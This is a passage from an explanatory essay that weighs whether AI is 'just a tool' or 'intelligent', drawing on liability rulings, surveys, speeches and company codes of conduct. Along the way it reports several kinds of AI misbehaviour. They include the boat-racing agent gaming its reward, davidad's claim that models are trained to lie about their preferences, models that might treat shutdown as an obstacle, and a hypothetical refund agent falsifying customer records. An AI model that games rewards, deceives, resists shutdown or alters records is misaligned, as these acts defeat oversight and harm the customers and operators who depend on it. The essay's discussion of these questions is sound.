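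The airline would have been no better off if the chatbot had been an agent, because a company can also be liable when an employee misinforms a customer. Moffatt's case differs from a Linux contributor's because of the user's role, not the AI. The contributor undertakes to check the AI's output before passing it on, while the customer is asking the airline what its rules are.

*Moffatt* has limited authority as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court, and Air Canada didn't tell it what kind of chatbot was involved. Lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

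A German court has since reached a similar conclusion about generative AI. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI summaries shown above its search results. The summaries connected two Munich publishers with scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. In effect, it claimed that the user, here the person reading the answer, is responsible. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

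In *AI and Liability* (2026), Schneier relates the ruling to an older distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company isn't liable for what callers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it publishes. Both rely on machines. They are treated differently because the newspaper chooses its words, while the phone company only transmits its callers' words.

According to Heaton, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders conclude that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. They use "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does. An agent in this sense serves someone else's ends by definition, which makes Claim 3, that no tool is an agent, especially implausible, at least if "tool" means a tool by role.

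Neither ruling concerned a system that acts over many steps, but California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers such systems too. It defines AI broadly, as systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. In a civil case, defendants who developed, modified or used the AI can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others were also at fault.

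Under California law, proving that an AI agent chose every step by itself would not be enough to clear a company of liability. This directly addresses Timaite and Castelle's worry that companies will blame the "agents" they sell. It also works whatever AI turns out to be, because the law doesn't call AI a tool or deny that it can be autonomous. The law names developers, modifiers and users, but leaves it to the courts to divide responsibility among them. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators want to add criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, partly because of cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

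### What people mean by "intelligent"

People use "intelligent" just as loosely. They may mean that AI performs well on difficult tasks, that it understands what it is doing, that it is dangerous, or that it is worth buying.

People can call AI a tool and still think it performs well. Torvalds calls it a tool and, in the same statement, says it is clearly useful, though he thinks that may not have been so clear a year earlier. He sees its usefulness as a reason to accept it as one more tool.

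In *Rethinking intelligence*, Correia (2026) argues that when teachers call a tool intelligent, they suggest that it can teach, understands the learner, exercises judgement and has some authority in the classroom. Correia traces "intelligence" to the Latin *intelligere*, to understand, and says that the concept historically applied only to conscious, reasoning beings. In Correia's view, AI systems retrieve, recombine and predict, but they don't understand or intend anything. Correia worries that learners who credit them with understanding may let the systems think for them.

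The history of the word is weak evidence about what it means now. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, but nobody now infers that a laptop is a person. The worry about learners is more serious, because someone who has seen a chatbot solve a hard problem may also trust its opinion of an essay. But this is a reason for teachers to explain what the systems do badly, which they would have to do whatever the systems were called.

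Correia proposes replacements such as "collective memory interface", "cognitive amplifier", "knowledge assistant" and "thinking support tool". "Knowledge assistant" is an odd choice, because assistants are usually people who understand what they are helping with. Correia also calls it a harmful fiction to describe people and AI as partners, but later in the article compares generative AI to a "generative partner". It is evidently hard to describe these systems for long without borrowing words from human relationships. In an earlier version of the argument, Correia calls the tools powerful and valuable, so Correia accepts that AI performs well and denies only that it understands.

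Correia also complains about the label "AI-powered", which sellers attach to everything from spam filters to photo editors. In this use, "intelligent" means little more than "worth buying". Customers wouldn't mind learning that a spam filter understood nothing, as long as it blocked spam.

In his 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and thinks AI is dangerous, compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark says people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He says some people are spending a great deal of money to convince the public that AI is just a tool and that machines are things people master. Clark therefore takes "just a tool" mainly as a claim about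 control.

Clark gives several reasons to think that developers have weak control over their AI systems. They grow these systems more than they design them, and don't fully understand the results. Anthropic's newest model at the time showed more signs of recognising its own situation, which Clark compares to a hammer coming off the production line and saying that it is a hammer. He also describes a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It scored points by repeatedly driving over the same target, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race.

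Clark says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is really self-aware, because a system that only behaved as though it knew what it was would be just as hard to explain and predict. So when he calls AI a "creature", he doesn't mean that it feels. Someone could agree with Leo that AI feels no pain and with Clark that nobody fully controls it.

The boat shows how developers can lose control of a system, but it is a poor example of intelligence making a system dangerous. The program could play one game, and it went wrong because the developers rewarded it for points when they wanted something else. The same mistake would be more serious in a more intelligent system, which could do more in pursuit of the wrong target. Clark's argument that intelligence leads to danger also depends on his claim that systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter. He bases this claim on his own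 experience, and the evidence on long tasks doesn't settle it.

Even if Clark is right about control, AI may still be a tool for the reasons Huahai gave. Being unpredictable doesn't make something a creature, since the weather is unpredictable too and isn't a creature.

AI can also be dangerous without escaping anyone's control. In the September blog post *AI is not "just a tool"*, Brett Codes (2026) points out that nothing happens if someone types "try to hack into this server" into a text editor, but an AI agent might try to do it. The agent would be doing what its user asked, and the danger would come from how much it can do for the wrong person. Codes also accuses the heads of AI companies of making alarming statements partly to raise their companies' market value. If that is true, calling AI dangerous can be a way of promoting it.

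### Trained as a creature, used as a tool

According to Center for Humane Technology's *Claude, The Doctor Will See You Now*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier also contrasts tools with creatures. He says people pick up a tool, use it on purpose and put it down, whereas a creature has its own goals and acts on people as much as they act on it. Elavsky's chair acts on people too, so the distinction must depend mainly on goals.

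The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, thinks that developers should make AI more like a creature. He made the case on the podcast episode *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself* (2026) in April. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced models are smart enough that they must have developed opinions and beliefs of their own.
2. Some developers train them to present themselves as tools with no internal states.
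3. This trains the models to lie, both to users and to themselves.
4. Models that learn to lie about themselves are less trustworthy in general.

Davidad contrasted OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which he said was deceptive about its lack of preferences, with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a long description of the values and character it should have, and he thinks this makes the model more trustworthy overall.

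His first premise is too strong if it means that intelligence must bring goals or feelings. It is more plausible if it means only quasi-beliefs and quasi-preferences of the kind Chalmers describes, which are partly testable. If a model says it doesn't mind which of two tasks it does, but picks the same one every time researchers offer it the choice, its description of itself is wrong, whether or not it feels anything. But if a model has no feelings, training it to profess them would be just as misleading as training it to deny feelings it had. This supports training models to describe themselves accurately, which may not always mean training them to sound like creatures.

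Davidad also warned against thinking of AI as a tool, saying that "tools don't lie to you but creatures do". A mere tool, such as a broken fuel gauge, can mislead people, but it can't lie because it has no beliefs to misrepresent. A tool by role can lie if it has a mind. For example, a smuggler might use threats to make a courier lie at customs. If AI systems lie, they are not mere tools, but people could still be using them as tools.

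This makes it possible to accept davidad's advice about training and still use AI as a tool. Similarly, guide dog trainers have to treat the dogs as animals with fears and habits, and owners then rely on the dogs to cross the road. Calling AI a tool in everyday life may also remind people that a chatbot isn't a friend or therapist, which is useful because some users form unhealthy attachments.

But the reminder could also mislead. Users who think a chatbot is like a fuel gauge will look out for errors but may not notice flattery or manipulation. And if davidad is right that models have preferences of their own, it is harder to be sure that using them as tools doesn't wrong them.

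### Where the two descriptions conflict

The table sets each meaning of "just a tool" against each meaning of "intelligent", and gives the answer to whether the two conflict.

| "Just a tool" | It performs well | It understands | It is dangerous | It is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no mind | No | Yes | No | No |
| Its user is responsible | No | No | No | No |
| It is under control | No | No | Only if it is dangerous because it is hard to control | No |
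| People ought to keep it a tool | No | Perhaps, on moral grounds | No | No |

The clearest conflict is between calling AI a tool because it has no mind and calling it intelligent because it understands. Leo's address shows that a speaker can easily avoid this conflict by using "intelligent" to describe what the technology can do, without implying that it has a mind. The passage he quotes from his encyclical refers to "so-called" artificial intelligences just before denying that they know anything from the inside. Later he calls the same systems "intelligent technologies" and asks that they serve the common good.

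Holding the user responsible doesn't conflict with any of the four. Employers often have to answer for the work of employees who understand it well. If an AI system understood enough to share the blame, its user wouldn't necessarily bear less. People also expect users to take more care with more dangerous things.

An AI system can be both dangerous and under control, depending on where the danger comes from. If Clark is right that AI systems pursue targets nobody intended, they are not fully under control. But a system that breaks into a server for a criminal is under control, and it is dangerous because it does what the criminal asks.

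The claim that people ought to keep AI as a tool can't contradict a description of what AI is like now. If AI is dangerous, many people would see that as a reason to keep it as a tool. An AI system's understanding could be a reason not to, if the system also had ends of its own, because Ober and Tasioulas's objection to using rational beings as tools would then apply.

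## Two camps or one confused view

Anyone who follows the debate about AI hears that the systems are intelligent and also that they are only tools. At least four hypotheses could explain this:

- Separate camps: some people call AI intelligent, and different people call it a tool. If so, few people should accept both descriptions when somebody asks them.
- Contradictory beliefs: the same people accept both, and what they mean by one rules out what they mean by the other. If they had to explain themselves, they should get stuck or take something back.
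- Two senses: the same people accept both but mean compatible things, such as that AI solves hard problems and that it has no plans of its own. They should be able to explain both descriptions without taking anything back.
- Convenient wording: speakers choose whichever word helps them at the time. The word should then change with the audience, or with whether there is credit or blame to hand out, even if the system stays the same.

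Different hypotheses may be true of different people. The convenient wording hypothesis is also compatible with any of the others, because someone can choose a word for its usefulness and still be right. The contradictory beliefs hypothesis requires the most assumptions, because the two descriptions conflict only for someone who also accepts claims 2 and 3 in the same sense of "agent".

### Merging several people into one

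When two camps disagree, readers can easily mistake their views for a single contradictory one. Someone who reads one post about how intelligent AI is and another that calls it a mere tool may conclude that people online contradict themselves, even though different people wrote the posts.

Internet users call this mistake the Goomba fallacy. According to Know Your Meme's *The Goomba Fallacy*, the name comes from a cartoon posted on X in January 2024. In it, two Goombas, mushroom-like enemies from the Super Mario games, post opposite opinions. A third reads both posts, imagines a single Goomba who holds both opinions, and decides that everyone else on the site is stupid. English in Progress' *Goomba fallacy explained* also defines the term as mistaking two groups with contradictory views for one group that contradicts itself.

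The blogger Glyph describes this mistake in *DANGIT*, writing that "to be self-contradictory, one needs to have a self." If interior designers on the internet seem to love bare Scandinavian rooms one week and ornate Rococo ones the next, most likely minimalists wrote some of the posts and Rococo enthusiasts wrote the others.

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that two conflicting opinions must belong to different people. Know Your Meme quotes a Tumblr user who guessed that at least 80 per cent of posts accusing people of inconsistency describe two different people. Even if that is right, some of the accusations are fair. Identifying them requires evidence about individuals.

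### How many people must hold both views

Two percentages from the same poll can sometimes prove that some people hold both views, even if nobody counted them. Suppose a share $p$ of respondents call AI intelligent, a share $q$ call it a tool, and a share $b$ do both. Adding $p$ and $q$ counts the people who do both twice, so the share who accept at least one description is $p + q - b$. This can't be more than 1, so $b$ must be at least $p + q - 1$. It also can't be larger than $p$ or $q$:

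$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people call AI intelligent and 70 call it a tool. Only 30 people don't call it a tool, so at least 30 of the 60 must call it both, and all 60 might. If the figures are 45 and 50 instead, anywhere from 0 to 45 people could call it both. Separate camps could therefore fully explain the second poll, but not the first.

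*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a January 2025 Elon University survey of 500 Americans who used language models. Of these, 53 per cent thought the models would probably surpass human intelligence in most important ways within a decade, and 55 per cent thought people would probably control them. These figures add up to 108 per cent, so at least 8 per cent of the sample expected both. However, the margin of error was 5.1 percentage points, and if both figures were too high by that much, the minimum would fall to zero. Human control is also only one of the things people mean by "tool".

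Another pair of answers in Rainie's report bears more directly on what people mean by "intelligent". Forty-nine per cent of users said the models they used were smarter than them, but only 39 per cent said their main model showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. So at least 10 per cent of the sample called the models smarter than themselves without saying their main model could think, although sampling error could just about account for this gap too. Their answers would not make sense if being smart required thinking, but would if "smarter" meant that the models knew more or gave better answers.

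YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports a July 2026 poll of 1,110 US adult citizens, of whom 33 per cent said AI was better at thinking than the average person and 29 per cent said it was worse. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44 per cent rated AI above people, but only 25 per cent did so on questions that require creativity. Two respondents could therefore agree about everything AI can do and still disagree about whether it thinks well, if one had factual knowledge in mind and the other had creativity. The poll can't show how many of those who rated AI highly also regard it as a tool.

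People may not be thinking of the same technology. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) asked US adults in February 2026 what type of technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent mentioned robots and science fiction. Someone who calls a chatbot a tool doesn't disagree with someone who thinks a film robot has a mind of its own.

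### Metaphors and mental abilities

Research on metaphors seems at first to support separate camps. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 what AI is like and why. They used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 kinds of metaphor. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 per cent each, followed by a search engine at 9 per cent and an assistant at 8 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent compared AI to a thief. Over the period, metaphors that made AI sound human became 34 per cent more common. People compared it more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

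But each person gave only one metaphor, so we can't tell how many who wrote "brain" would also have accepted "tool". Some answers combine the two. Cheng and colleagues classed "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet" as a tool metaphor and "an external brain you can access to help you solve problems" as a brain metaphor, yet both people seem to have had an intelligent tool in mind.

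In two experiments reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues came closer to asking the same people about both. The participants were American adults without specialised knowledge of AI. Some watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The rest watched no video. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video explained what tasks they are good for, and the companion video described them as having intentions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have various mental capacities.

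Chen and colleagues tested 470 people in November 2024 and another 604 in August 2025. The later group rated language models on ten capacities. Five of them, including having intelligence, reasoning and knowing things, averaged 5.22. The other five, including having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will, averaged 2.19. So on average the same people rated language models high on cognitive abilities and low on much of what would make them thick agents, as the two-senses hypothesis predicts.

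Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the video presenting language models as tools lowered people's ratings of the models' cognitive abilities. It should have lowered them if people assumed that no tool could be intelligent. The companion video did change ratings, so participants weren't just ignoring the videos. In 2024, people who had watched the companion video gave cognitive abilities an average rating of 5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else.

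Still, nobody asked the participants whether they thought language models were tools. The cognitive abilities also included doing computations, which may have raised the average, since people would grant that ability to a pocket calculator. The results make it unlikely that most people see a conflict between the two descriptions, but they don't show what any particular participant believed.

### Praising a calculator

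Contradictory beliefs may be easier to find by comparing what people say about AI with how they treat it. In *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) asked 22 researchers to use a chatbot to summarise fictional interviews and suggest research questions. One participant compared AI to a car and called it "just a glorified chatbot", but wrote "Excellent work!" to the chatbot. Another, who compared AI to a powerful calculator, began by telling the chatbot it was an experienced researcher.

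Gulay and colleagues call this mismatch "relational dissonance" and don't treat it as an error. They are right, because neither participant needed to believe anything inconsistent. Telling a chatbot that an answer was good can improve its next answer, and users often give chatbots a role to get better answers. Politeness can also be a habit, just as people swear at printers without believing that printers have feelings.

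*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) discusses a harder case, in which 22 people talked to a chatbot named Day and half of them said it had its own agenda. They all reinterpreted their conversations when they learned what strategies its programmers had given it, but they still said things like "Day wanted depth". They may have been taking the intentional stance, as people do towards chess programs. However, participants also felt guilty after trolling Day, which is odder if they believed that nobody could wrong it. But a feeling can outlast the belief that produced it, as when someone still fears a spider they know is harmless.

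People who use AI for companionship seem the least settled. According to *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), they often went back and forth between treating AI as a partner and as "just a machine". One who had formed a romantic relationship with ChatGPT wondered whether the relationship was self-deception. But alternating between two views is different from believing both at once. These users seem unsure what AI is, and at least some of them know they are unsure.

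### Who gains from each word

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a neural network, for $432,500. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes how people talked about it. Obvious, the Paris collective that selected and printed the picture, told reporters that an artificial intelligence had managed to create art. Obvious received all the money, while Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code it had apparently reused, received nothing. In a single statement, Christie's said both that artists already used AI as a tool and that an algorithm had "entirely" realised this artwork.

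The statement about the algorithm was false if it meant that nobody else contributed, and it made the picture sound more remarkable. This is good evidence that speakers choose convenient wording. It also suggests testing whether the wording has the effect they want.

Epstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment. Some participants read that a human artist had used AI as a tool to make a picture, and others read about an AI artist that acted by itself. Those who read about the AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also gave the technologist a larger share of an award or a fine, and the artist a smaller one.

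The experiment concerned only art, and the AI in the agent version both acted more independently and sounded more human, so either difference could have caused the effect. But the result complicates the worry, which Timaite and Castelle share, that companies call their products agents to avoid blame. Calling the system an agent increased the technologist's share of a fine, and a company that develops an AI system is in the technologist's position.

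If the same pattern holds outside art, we should expect a developer who chooses words for convenience to call a system an "agent" when it succeeds and a "tool" when it fails. We should expect the reverse from a user, who would say "I made this with a tool" to take credit and "the AI did it" to avoid blame. Air Canada's case fits, because the company was a user when it seemed to disown its chatbot.

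### Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that such systems were good at tasks rather than jobs. In January 2025 he wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Timaite and Castelle cite this as hype, and report him as claiming that these virtual employees would lead to "great, broadly-distributed outcomes". But Altman's next sentence, after the one about agents, attributes those outcomes to putting "great tools in the hands of people".

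Altman went from expecting AI to do tasks to expecting it to do jobs, which was reasonable because AI agents can now work for much longer than GPT-4 could. This change did not require him to take back his denial that GPT-4 was a creature. At the hearing he stressed how much control people have over GPT-4, and an AI agent can do a job under its user's control. "Join the workforce" is misleading only if it suggests that the agents have careers and interests as employees do.

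Each phrase also suited its audience, since "tool" is reassuring to senators considering regulation and "join the workforce" is exciting to customers. But he kept using "tool" while promoting agents, which he probably wouldn't have done if convenience were the whole explanation. The two-senses hypothesis fits his statements better, with convenience affecting which sense he emphasised.

OpenAI takes a similar position in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which explains changes to its public description of how its models should behave. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within boundaries OpenAI sets, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of this. That describes a tool by its role. But OpenAI also lists care among its five main values, and says that where instructions run out, more capable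 models need judgement, which people don't expect from a simple tool like a hammer.

Something can use judgement about how to serve ends that other people have set, so there is no contradiction here. The document sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, which doesn't require OpenAI to believe that they care about anyone. But OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. If a model came to endorse those principles for its own reasons, calling it "a tool, not a creature" would be harder to defend, even if it remained just as obedient.

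Microsoft's statements differ more in tone. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the company's draft code for its models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A month later, in The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, Microsoft's chief executive compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised.

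Nadella's description of models as insiders fits well with the code's description of them as tools. The word "insider" might suggest an agent, since it normally refers to a person, such as an employee with access to confidential files. But the code has to require models to accept shutdown because, as Soares warned, they might otherwise treat it as an obstacle. Nadella likewise said that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Both assume that models have thin agency and that people should keep them in the role of tools.

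The comparison with insiders covers what a model can access and what it could do with that access. It does not extend to responsibility, because a company can dismiss or sue an employee who leaks its files but has no such remedy against a model.

Executives have products to sell, whereas Mike Masnick mainly writes about technology. In Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026), he calls AI a tool and describes agentic AI as tools that "actually *do things*". He also asks whether the person is sometimes the tool. His example, borrowed from Cory Doctorow, is a delivery driver whose van is full of AI cameras that report any lapse to the boss. Masnick obviously doesn't think the driver lacks a mind, so he must be using "tool" to describe a role, which AI can fill however intelligent it is.

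### Replacing the disputed words

One way to find out whether two people really disagree is to ask them to say what they expect to happen without using the disputed words.

Suppose Ruth and Omar run a company that sells concert tickets, and an AI agent handles their refunds. Ruth says it is just a tool. Omar says it can't be, because when the payment system broke last week, the agent found another way to send the money. A colleague asks them to continue the discussion without saying "tool", "agent" or "intelligent".

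Ruth and Omar both expect the system to work through the claims they give it and then stop. They also expect it to look for another way to finish if a step fails, as Ruth saw it do last week. If they ask it to write advertisements tomorrow, neither expects it to keep sending refunds. They agree that the company must bear the cost if the system pays the wrong customer. Up to this point their dispute was about words, since Ruth meant that the system works for them and Omar meant that it figures out how to do that work.

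The colleague then asks what would happen if they told the system to reduce the cost of refunds. Ruth expects it to apply the existing rules more strictly. Omar thinks that in about one valid claim in a hundred it would alter the customer's record to make the claim look invalid. This is a real disagreement, and they can test it by giving the system 500 invented claims that are all valid. If Omar is right, and each claim carries a separate 1 per cent risk, the chance that it alters none of the records is:

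$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

That is less than 1 per cent, so finding no altered records would be strong evidence against Omar, if the system treats invented claims like real ones. If they found several, Ruth would have to change her mind about what the system does, but she could still call it a tool, though a dangerous one.

Omar also objects when Ruth sends the system rude messages, because he thinks they might hurt it. Ruth thinks it can't be hurt. They may agree about everything the system will do in response and still disagree about whether it can be hurt, and that disagreement isn't about what words mean. The method therefore has to replace disputed words with specific claims, which needn't all be predictions. For example, "It can suffer" is a specific claim even if nobody knows how to test it.

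Surveys can use the method too. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) gave 303 researchers a list of possible criteria for intelligence, each briefly defined. Between 83 and 86 per cent chose each of generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and their choices hardly varied between fields. But only 29 per cent agreed that the language models of the time were intelligent, and more than half thought the models lacked each of those three abilities.

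Since the researchers largely shared a standard, much of their disagreement was probably about whether the models met it. Some may still have been about what "intelligent" means, because people can agree that adaptability matters without agreeing on how much is enough. Højer and colleagues collected the answers by January 2025, and models have improved so much since that the 29 per cent figure may be out of date. Even so, the survey is the best evidence here for separate camps, at least among researchers and on whether AI is intelligent.

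Pollsters could test all four hypotheses, starting by asking the same people whether AI is intelligent and whether it is only a tool. If hardly anyone said yes to both, that would favour separate camps. Pollsters could then ask those who did say yes to both whether AI has goals of its own. Someone who said it did, and still called it only a tool, would probably have contradictory beliefs, while someone who said it only solves problems for people would be using two senses. To test for convenient wording, pollsters could show half the respondents a story about an AI system's success and the other half one about the same system's failure before asking these questions, then compare how many in each half called it a tool.
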